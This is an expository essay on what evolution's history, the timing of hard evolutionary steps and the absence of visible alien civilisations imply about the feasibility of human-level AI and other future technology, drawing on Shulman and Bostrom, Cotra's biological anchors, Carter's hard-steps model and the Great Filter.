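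Shulman considers three remaining possibilities. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. Second, the evolution from animals like crows and chimpanzees to humans may be very hard, although the timing of evolution makes several hard steps so late unlikely. Third, the common ancestor may by luck have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Only the first possibility clearly supports Moravec and Chalmers, but even the third would be little obstacle to an engineer who could copy the design.

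### The cost of running evolution again

Even if evolution needed no special luck, engineers would need enough computing power to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much by counting neurons, because testing the candidates usually takes the most computation in artificial evolution, and here each test could mean simulating a brain as it develops and learns. They assume that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, for a total of 10²⁴. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵.

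To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than nature. That is equivalent to simulating 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at their natural speed. The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs.

| Type of simulation | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second to rerun evolution in a year |
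|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure agrees with their estimates of the computation needed per neuron, but the lower one should be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed 10¹⁶ operations a second, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, the K computer's successors would reach about 10³¹, roughly the stated minimum, in a century. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

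Computing power for AI has grown much faster than that. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or increases tenfold in about two years. But part of that growth comes from spending more and building more chips. Shulman and Bostrom expected larger numbers of machines to add only a few factors of ten.

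Engineers could also search more efficiently than nature did. Much of evolution involved things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Dangerous environments killed many animals before a better ability to learn could help them. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding these inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 would bring the most detailed simulation down to 10¹⁹ operations a second, not far beyond the K computer, while a reduction of 5 would leave the least demanding one at 10²⁹. Because of this uncertainty, they doubt that this version of the argument can succeed by itself.

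### The evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation as part of a forecast of when AI would become "transformative", meaning able to greatly speed up the growth of the world economy. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six estimates of how much computation it would take to train such AI with the methods of 2020, each starting from a biological quantity, or "anchor".

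| Anchor | Median operations for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Network on the scale of the brain, short tasks | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Network on the scale of the brain, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Network on the scale of the brain, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

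The length of a task is how much experience the network needs before it can learn whether it did well, which ranges from seconds to years. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

To calculate the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that our typical ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm. Around 10²¹ such animals, each performing the equivalent of 10⁴ operations a second, would together perform 10²⁵ operations a second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that adds up to 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding simulation needs nearly the same total, since running 10³⁴ operations a second for a year takes about 3 × 10⁴¹. Their most detailed simulation would need ten billion times as many.

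Cotra's forecast uses the evolution anchor mainly as an upper bound. Cotra gives a 90% probability that 10⁴¹ operations, or some approach requiring less computation, would be enough for transformative AI, and assumes that otherwise it will not arrive this century. One reason for this confidence is the performance of AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its training used about 10²³ operations, fewer than evolution performed in one second by Cotra's estimate. If AI researchers searched no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first animals with neurons.

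Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. That could be an enormous amount. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, lists a figure of 10⁶⁰ operations for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. But nobody has shown that intelligence requires such a detailed simulation. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably work better.

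Ahuja and Schmidt also check the total by calculating how much computation all the sunlight that has reached the Earth could have powered. They get 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations at the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of the whole body. They regard both figures as upper limits, because most of that energy never went into anything as efficient as a brain. This supports Cotra's figure as a generous estimate of the computation that took place on Earth, but it doesn't show whether that much computation would usually produce intelligence.

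The forecaster Ege Erdil raises that problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, repeating the Earth's history once would probably fail. Engineers might need to repeat it a million times, which would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt's review uses this millionfold increase as the upper end of the correction. But the correction is larger if intelligence is rarer than that, and in an infinite universe it could be arbitrarily rare.

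In the discussion below the post, Erdil finds a reason why the correction may be smaller. Running one planet for longer can be far more effective than running many planets for the same time. Suppose intelligence requires N hard steps in order, where a hard step is one that usually takes longer than the planet remains habitable. The chance of completing them all in a time T is then roughly proportional to Tᴺ. If the chance in one planet's history is 1 in 10²⁰, as Erdil infers from an estimate of how far apart expanding civilisations arise, the time needed for a good chance of success grows by a factor of

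10^(20/N)

The factor is the full 10²⁰ with one hard step, 10¹⁰ with two, and 100 with ten. A factor of 100 would raise the anchor to 10⁴³. The factor also depends on how rare intelligence is. If it arises on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, even ten steps would leave a factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

The correction should also include only the luck that engineers would have to repeat. Cotra's total begins with the first neurons, so an improbable origin of life doesn't raise it. Octopuses and crows are evidence against a large correction for the stretch from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals. The correction may still need to account for luck in the design of the first nervous systems and in the final stretch to human intelligence.

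### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's original forecast put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s. Scott Alexander concludes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that most of its assumptions held up but that the date no longer seems plausible. AI did improve as companies built larger data centres, and Cotra came close on how much they would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Cotra's main error was to underestimate how quickly researchers would find more efficient ways to train AI. Cotra assumed training efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%.

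Effective computing power, which counts both more computation and better use of it, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. GPT-3, the leading system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander estimates that human-level AI would need about 10¹² times as much effective computing power. Growth of that size takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model that included AI speeding up its own development, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into it, the median moved to 2030.

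Cotra took the rate of efficiency gains mainly from one study of image recognition, and said that this part of the forecast had received the least attention. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted other parts of the model if the efficiency figure had been different. Alexander replied that Cotra had little else to go on, and that even rounding the study's figure up instead of down would have given a date far too late. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to 2040, changed several other parts of the model, so Cotra had had room to choose. Neither can prove the point from the published numbers. Cotra's later forecasts have also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reports that January predictions about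 AI's progress in software engineering that year already looked much too conservative with ten months left.

None of this tests the evolution anchor directly. The forecast date was too late mainly because Cotra underestimated one growth rate, and Alexander finds that keeping only the anchor for a brain-scale network and medium tasks would hardly have changed the date. If the 10.7-fold growth continued, effective computing power would reach even the evolution anchor in about 2038, compared with about 2052 at the rate Cotra expected. But the faster growth may not last that long.

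### Evidence from the machines themselves

Researchers reached today's AI without repeating evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that the best known way to use a computing budget is to train one large model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. If the computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year since GPT-3, in line with measured growth, those runs now use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is several hundred trillion times less than the evolution anchor.

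These systems can do some of the hardest intellectual work that people do, including original mathematics at a level that only evolved minds had reached before. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that September, found by about 10,000 AI agents.

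The proofs are strong evidence against the argument in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a forum post that reverses Moravec's conclusion. The post conjectures that designing a general intelligence from scratch is computationally intractable, and that evolution succeeded only by incredible luck somewhere in an infinite universe. It divides the human mind into an easy part, which natural selection could improve, and a hard part, which appeared by chance and which engineers would have to copy from the brain. A commenter objected that a problem that is intractable for very large cases can still be manageable at human scale, and the author agreed that this was possible.

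AI companies built systems that prove famous theorems without first deciphering the brain. A defender of the post could reply that training on human writing copies what brains have already worked out. That reply would save the claim that evolution was lucky, but not the prediction that scientists would have to reverse-engineer the brain before AI could be built.

The reply does show why AI's success is poor evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. A language model starts with a huge record of what intelligent animals have thought, which evolution lacked when it started with worms. Intelligence may therefore be fairly easy to build even if it hardly ever evolves, so we can't conclude from Claude's proof that many planets have civilisations.

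Today's AI systems, though, are much better evidence that human-level AI is feasible than our own origins are. People would still have been here if AI research had failed, so they could have observed either outcome. Suppose someone thinks that systems as capable as today's had a 50% chance of existing by now if engineers can reach human-level AI this century, and a 5% chance if they can't. The existence of these systems then favours feasibility by 10 to 1. Under SSA in a very large universe, the evolution of humans gives a ratio of 1 to 1, which is no evidence either way.

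The evolutionary argument is still somewhat useful for abilities that machines lack. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a clear signal of success, but much human work has no such test. Current systems also need far more examples than a person does to learn many skills. The human brain is proof that a single physical system can learn quickly and do all this work. Octopuses and crows suggest that fairly flexible learning, at least, is not extremely hard to reach from a simple nervous system. Neither fact helps much in predicting whether engineers will close the remaining gaps in two years or twenty.

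## What does the date of our arrival say about the unlikely steps behind us?

Octopuses and crows don't help us judge how likely the origin of life was, or the change from apes to people. Researchers have tried to use dates to judge those steps instead.

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, started from a coincidence. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, and the Sun will burn steadily for a total of about 10 billion years. The pace of evolution depends on how complicated living things are, and the Sun's lifetime depends on how weak gravity is, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be within a factor of about two of each other.

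If civilisations typically took ten million years to evolve, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If they typically took a trillion years, hardly any planet would produce one before its star stopped shining steadily, and most of the few that did would take up a good part of the available time. Carter concluded that the typical time is far longer than planets stay habitable, so civilisations like ours must be very rare.

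Estimates of the time available have since fallen. Based on climate models, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion years. We can take the total as 5.6 billion years, of which 4.5 billion have passed, and suppose that intelligence depends on a single lucky event with the same chance every year.

| Average wait for the event | Planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years | Successful planets that take more than 4.5 billion years |
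|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | Nearly all | 3 in 10²⁰ |
| 5 billion years | 67% | 12% |
| 1 trillion years | 0.6% | 20% |

Our late arrival practically rules out the short wait but hardly distinguishes the other two, favouring a trillion years over 5 billion by only 1.6 to 1. Carter set aside waits of a few billion years because someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude should give little probability to the one that happens to match the Sun's lifetime. The conclusion that we are rare therefore depends on that very broad prior as much as on the date.

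It also depends on looking only at the planets that succeed, as SSA does in a very large universe. Under SIA, we also have to account for how many planets succeed, so we multiply the last two columns. The result favours the 5-billion-year wait over the trillion-year one by about 73 to 1.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, objects to Carter's related claim that the existence of life on Earth is no evidence about how easily life begins. Whitmire argues that Carter fails to treat life on Earth as old evidence, something we knew before we compared the hypotheses. Scientists often count old evidence in favour of a theory. But to count this fact, we have to decide how probable it was that we would find life on our own planet, and SSA and SIA differ on that probability.

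### Five locks and one hour

Carter's model allows for several hard steps, each of which usually takes longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson that shows what such steps look like afterwards. Each person has one hour to open five locks in a row by trying combinations at random. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the people who open all five.

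Among the successes, the two easiest locks take about their usual times. The one-hour lock takes 0.20 hours on average, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take 0.24 hours each, and about 0.24 hours are left at the end. A lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the 100-hour lock. You could tell from the times alone which locks were easy, but not how hard the others were.

To see why, suppose that two steps have small yearly chances λ₁ and λ₂, and that the second can happen only after the first. Every pair of dates in the right order is about equally likely, with probability density λ₁λ₂. If we plot the date of one step against the date of the other, the pairs in which both happen by time t fill a triangle of area t²/2. The chance of finishing both steps by then is therefore about λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, it is

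P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

To consider only planets that finish before their habitable period ends at time T, divide this by the same expression with T in place of t:

P(finished by t, given finished by T) = (t / T)ⁿ

The yearly chances cancel, so the finishing date is evidence about how many hard steps there were but not about how hard they were. The steps fall like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. They divide the line into n + 1 stretches, including the one after the last step, and each stretch has an average length of T/(n + 1).

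Cancer researchers use the same mathematics. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the model dates from 1953 in cancer research, data there have confirmed the power law, and researchers sometimes use it to infer how many rare mutations a cancer needs.

### How many steps fit

With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or 21.6%. Hanson's calculation, with 1.1 billion years remaining, gave 21%.

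| Hard steps | Chance of arriving this early or earlier | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion years |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.06 billion years |

Carter originally allowed only one or two steps, because the Sun seemed to be only halfway through its useful life. After estimates of the remaining time fell, Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the number. Other researchers have found that four steps fit best, or have accepted as many as twelve.

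Published estimates of the biosphere's remaining lifetime range from about 1 to 1.9 billion years. At the upper end, the chance of arriving this early after seven hard steps falls to about 8%. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, note that a longer future for the biosphere implies fewer hard steps, but that even one could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare. Carter likewise argued that a single step with an average wait of ten billion times the Sun's lifetime would be enough to make us unique in our galaxy.

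### The last six million years

Shulman and Bostrom use the model to limit where in our evolutionary history difficulties for AI engineers could lie. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were seven hard steps and evolution completed the last of them only when humans appeared. The other six fell at random in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. So at most one hard step probably separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

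This matters because the human brain could otherwise have needed dozens of extraordinarily lucky changes after that split, and engineers might have had to find a substitute for each one. But the one step possible under the model could still be arbitrarily hard. The limit is also much weaker for longer periods. There is a 55% chance that at least one of the other six steps took place in the 560 million years since our last common ancestor with octopuses, so convergent evolution is better evidence for that period.

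Shulman and Bostrom admit that we cannot detect some kinds of bad luck from the dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one early design in a million can develop into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first prevents the others from becoming established. Almost no planet would then produce such a brain, but the history of the few that did would look ordinary.

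Catastrophes can also undo a step. A fragile new form of life that is exposed for a billion years will probably be lost, so in the histories that succeed, the remaining steps tend to happen quickly. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extended Carter's model to include such setbacks. If they were common, there could have been more hard steps, closer together, than the simple model allows. Shulman and Bostrom expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since extra time also gives evolution more chances to succeed.

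### Four transitions and a very wide prior

Carter's argument used only the date of our arrival. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) added the dates of earlier transitions. Their longest sequence has four: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells) 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence about now. They assume that the Earth is habitable for 5.2 billion years in total, starting 4.2 billion years ago.

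In their model, each transition becomes possible once the previous one is complete, and then has a constant but unknown chance of happening each year. Their prior for the average wait gives equal weight to every order of magnitude from minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10¹⁹ years. They adjust for the selection effect by dividing the probability of the observed dates by the probability that all four transitions finish in time.

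The most probable average wait for each transition is close to the time it actually took. The average could be much longer than that, but it is very unlikely to be much shorter. A transition that took a billion years almost certainly doesn't take 100 million on average, though it could well take a million billion. The table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of completing all four transitions in time exceeds each stated value.

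| Chance per planet | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Better than 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| Better than 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Better than 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

Since there are about 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe, the bottom row implies that we are probably alone in it. The dates cut the odds of a better than 1% chance by a factor of several hundred. The result also depends on how many transitions the model includes. If it includes only the origin of life and intelligence, the probability in the bottom row is 68% instead of 11%.

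The upper limit of 10¹⁹ years also matters, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it arbitrary. In a version with three transitions, they would have to lower it to 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that an Earth-like planet has better than a one-in-ten chance. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, because a transition that needs many rare events to coincide could take almost any length of time. This justifies giving some weight to enormous waits, but it doesn't determine how much. The dates don't determine it either, because they fit all very long waits about equally well.

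Astronomers can check one of the model's predictions. Red dwarfs, the most common stars, last about a trillion years. If their planets stayed habitable 200 times as long as the Earth, two hard steps would be 200², or 40,000, times as likely to finish there, and we should expect to orbit one. We don't, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life. This conclusion assumes that we are typical observers, so it is subject to the usual disputes about reference classes. They also acknowledge that SIA would undermine their main result, but they defend the result by pointing to SIA's strange consequences elsewhere.

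### Waiting for oxygen

Carter found it hard to imagine why evolution would have been greatly delayed if intelligence normally evolves quickly. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues answer that geologists can suggest many reasons for a delay. They propose that there may be no hard steps at all, and that each transition happened fairly soon after the Earth's environment first allowed it.

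Oxygen is their main example. The atmosphere had almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, about halfway through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need some oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen has been reliably near its present level for only about the last 400 million years.

If the human window opened 400 million years ago and closes in 1.1 billion years, we arrived 27% of the way through a 1.5-billion-year period. That isn't late, so we no longer need hard steps to explain Carter's coincidence.

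The proposal works only if the environment was likely to change as it did. Mills and colleagues argue that once bacteria began producing oxygen by photosynthesis, it was bound to build up in the air, though the first rise could have taken from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. They do not know whether the Earth was typical. On other planets oxygen might build up faster, too late, or never. If the build-up was unlikely, the hard steps were geological instead of biological, and civilisations would still be rare.

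Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a model in which the last transitions could not begin until oxygen was available. Shorter waits became more probable, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligent life is below 1 in 10¹². This reply is weaker than it looks because it relies on the same broad prior. We would expect a short delay after oxygen arrived if the transitions were easy, and very long waits remain plausible only because of the selection effect.

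### Did each step happen only once?

The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and human beings. People call them improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so nobody thinks they are hard to evolve. Mills and colleagues doubt that a step must be improbable if it seems to have happened only once, because other lineages may have taken the same step and then disappeared.

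An amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how easily that could happen. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But *Paulinella*'s ancestors did much the same with a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known. Life itself may also have started several times, with only one line surviving.

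A successful lineage can also prevent others from evolving the same innovation. The first bacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any others that were starting to develop the same chemistry. Some innovations destroy the conditions that made them possible. Mills and colleagues call this "pulling up the ladder", a phrase they borrow from two other researchers. Life, for example, probably began without oxygen and then filled the air with it. Our species may have done something similar by driving Neanderthals to extinction.

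These are possibilities, and nobody has found a second origin of life. Mills and colleagues say they have not falsified the hard-steps model. But extinct lineages may be missing from the record of early evolution, just as closed funds are missing from a list of current mutual funds. If we would probably see only one surviving lineage whether a step was easy or hard, seeing only one is little evidence that the step was hard.

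### Even gaps and other planets

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post updated in February 2025. He grants that any one transition might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but says the proposal doesn't explain two facts that hard steps would: the transitions are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time that remains, and we see no other civilisations.

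The even spacing is weaker support than it appears. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, that the shortest is at least 0.5 billion years, and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps produce gaps that are equal on average, but individual gaps vary widely. If the three middle steps fell at random between the first and the last, there would be only about a 7% chance that all four gaps would be at least 0.5 billion years. The actual history is more regular than chance would usually produce, although the dates are uncertain and researchers chose which transitions to include.

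Hanson's objection still counts against a theory in which each delay had its own unrelated cause, because such delays could have differed by factors of thousands. A single slow process that set the timing of all the transitions could produce regular gaps, but Mills and colleagues have not yet shown that oxygen, or anything else, was that process.

They propose to find out by identifying exactly which conditions each transition needed and comparing them with reconstructions of the ancient Earth. They also want biologists to examine whether each transition was really unique and, if so, why. The most decisive test may come from telescopes that can analyse the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars.

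| Hypothesis | What astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is hard | Few planets with signs of life |
| Life is easy, but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard | Many planets like the early Earth, few with oxygen from life |
| No step is hard | Life at every stage, depending on the planet's age, and signs of technology on many older planets |

An oxygen-rich biosphere on a nearby planet would be good evidence that the early steps are not extremely hard, because we could have looked at that planet and found nothing. The later steps to animals or human-level intelligence could still be very unlikely.

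The SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations, says that its chances of success are significantly higher if Mills and colleagues are right. The dates alone do not show whether they are, because we would expect to arrive late whether evolution was delayed by unlikely steps or by a lack of oxygen. Averaging the two views can be misleading. Suppose our galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and there is a 25% probability that one in a thousand of them now has a technological civilisation and a 75% probability that we are alone. The expected number of civilisations is then about 250,000, but there is still a 75% chance that the galaxy contains no alien technology.

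## What does the absence of visible alien civilisations say about future technology?

If there are other civilisations, many of them are probably far older than ours and have had time to build machines we cannot yet build. Our failure to see any may therefore be evidence about what anyone can build. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the problem when he asked "Where are they?" in a conversation with colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950.

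Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 turned the question into an argument about self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. These hypothetical spacecraft would fly to another star, mine its asteroids and build copies of themselves, which would then fly on to other stars. If each probe makes two copies, the 39th generation has about 550 billion probes, more than the number of stars in our galaxy. Travel time is therefore the main limit. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years, plus the time spent at stops.

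Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that published estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy range from a million to ten billion years, with most around ten million. A civilisation that launched a single probe a billion years ago could have filled the galaxy long ago. Hart and Tipler concluded that no other technological civilisation has ever arisen here.

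### What must hold for the silence to count

That conclusion follows only if such probes can work, at least one civilisation would have sent them, and we would have noticed. A technology forecaster can also reverse the argument and treat the absence of probes as evidence that nobody can build them, but only if other civilisations existed to try.

A forecaster might give even odds that the probes are feasible, a 50% chance that an older civilisation has existed in our galaxy, a 90% chance that it would have sent probes if it could, and a 90% chance that we would have noticed them. If probes are feasible, the chance that we would have detected them is then 40.5%, so seeing none lowers the probability that they are feasible from 50% to 37%. If the forecaster gives only a 1% chance that an older civilisation has existed, the probability falls to 49.8%.

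Critics have questioned whether any civilisation would send probes. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that visitors might have deliberately avoided the solar system because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations build probes that hunt other probes. Kipping (2026) reviews the replies to these suggestions in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. An agreement to leave us alone would be hard to enforce across a galaxy that messages take tens of thousands of years to cross, and a later study found that hunters would not reduce the number of probes by much.

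Explanations that rely on what aliens want get weaker as the number of civilisations grows. If each has a 99% chance of deciding against probes, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that ten civilisations all decide against them. For a thousand civilisations the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, adds that if a civilisation's members compete and can act on different views, a few of them can start colonising while everyone else stays at home.

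Civilisations might also expand without filling the galaxy. In the simulations in *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even fast-growing civilisations often left large pockets of the galaxy empty, because they eventually kept only the planets best suited to life. Kipping argues that a planet's habitability should matter less to machines than to living settlers.

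### What the searches could have found

Whether we would have noticed visitors depends on what they did here. Hanson notes that we would know if they had taken Jupiter apart or rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, but that much smaller colonies could be hard to detect. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, calls the solar system a neglected place to look for alien technology, and expects traces of asteroid mining to be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. Ellery proposes looking on the Moon, where a nuclear reactor made from local materials would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. For now, the lack of known artefacts is good evidence against probes that take over whole planetary systems, but weak evidence against a probe that made a few copies and left.

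Searches beyond the solar system have limits too. The first three distances below come from Sandberg and colleagues, who warn that surveys of the whole sky may be much less sensitive.

| Target | What astronomers could detect | Found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio emissions like ours | Sources within about 60 light years | None |
| Powerful deliberate radio messages | Sources within about 100 to 4,800 light years | None |
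| Strong laser pulses | Sources within about 200 light years | None |
| Structures that enclose a star and collect its light | Infrared waste heat, though dust looks similar | None confirmed |
| Civilisations that use a whole galaxy's starlight | Galaxies with over 85% of their starlight in use | None in 100,000 galaxies |

Only a few thousand of the galaxy's roughly 300 billion stars lie within 60 light years, so we can infer almost nothing about the rest from our failure to overhear alien broadcasts. Waste heat is a better target because a civilisation emits it whether or not it wants to communicate. A civilisation that uses a galaxy's starlight has to release the energy again, mostly as infrared radiation. The Ĝ survey in the last row could easily have missed a civilisation that used 1% of its galaxy's starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still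 relies on that survey to support the view that civilisations powered by a galaxy's starlight are rare or absent.

### The Great Filter

Hanson's contribution was to treat the whole path from dead matter to visible expansion as one product. The path runs through a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our own stage, and finally an explosion of colonies. Then

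expected number of expanding civilisations = number of stars × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing one step after the previous one. Hanson takes the number of stars in our visible past to be about 10²¹. Since we see no expanding civilisation, the product of all the chances is probably not much more than 1 in 10²¹. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so small.

The silence limits only the product, so what it implies for our future depends on how hard the earlier steps were.

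| Stars that produce a civilisation at our stage | Number of such civilisations | Rough upper limit on each one's chance of expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²¹ | 1 | No limit |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 1 trillion | 1 in a trillion |

If the first row is right, the filter is behind us and technology forecasts need no change. If the last row is right, something stops practically every civilisation at our stage from expanding. They might destroy themselves, find travel between the stars too difficult, or all choose to stay home. Forecasters should distinguish these explanations, because only self-destruction would greatly lower the forecast for technologies unrelated to space travel. If starships are infeasible, for example, the sky would look empty even if every civilisation had commercial fusion power.

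A late filter also has to stop almost every civilisation that reaches it. If a trillion civilisations reached our stage and 99% died in nuclear wars, ten billion would remain to expand. Sandberg and colleagues regard such explanations as highly speculative because they require confident claims about all alien societies, when we cannot make similar claims about our own.

Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. About nine hard steps, the need for the right kind of planet, and one remaining danger make eleven obstacles. If each lets through 1% on average, they account for a filter of 1 in 10²². But if the remaining danger were average, humanity would have only a 1% chance of getting past it.

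On this view, finding alien life would be bad news. If microbes had evolved on Mars independently of those on Earth, the early steps would probably be easy, and more of the filter would have to come later. A radio signal from a civilisation like ours would be even worse, because it would suggest that nearly all the steps up to our stage are easy.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The absence of visible alien civilisations is surprising only if we expected to see some. That expectation often comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Authors usually enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of the resulting estimates, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations,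 with 64% of them above 100.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a made-up case to show what is wrong with multiplying best guesses. In it, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and we know only that each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up. The median is only about 9, and a galaxy is probably empty when several factors are small at once.

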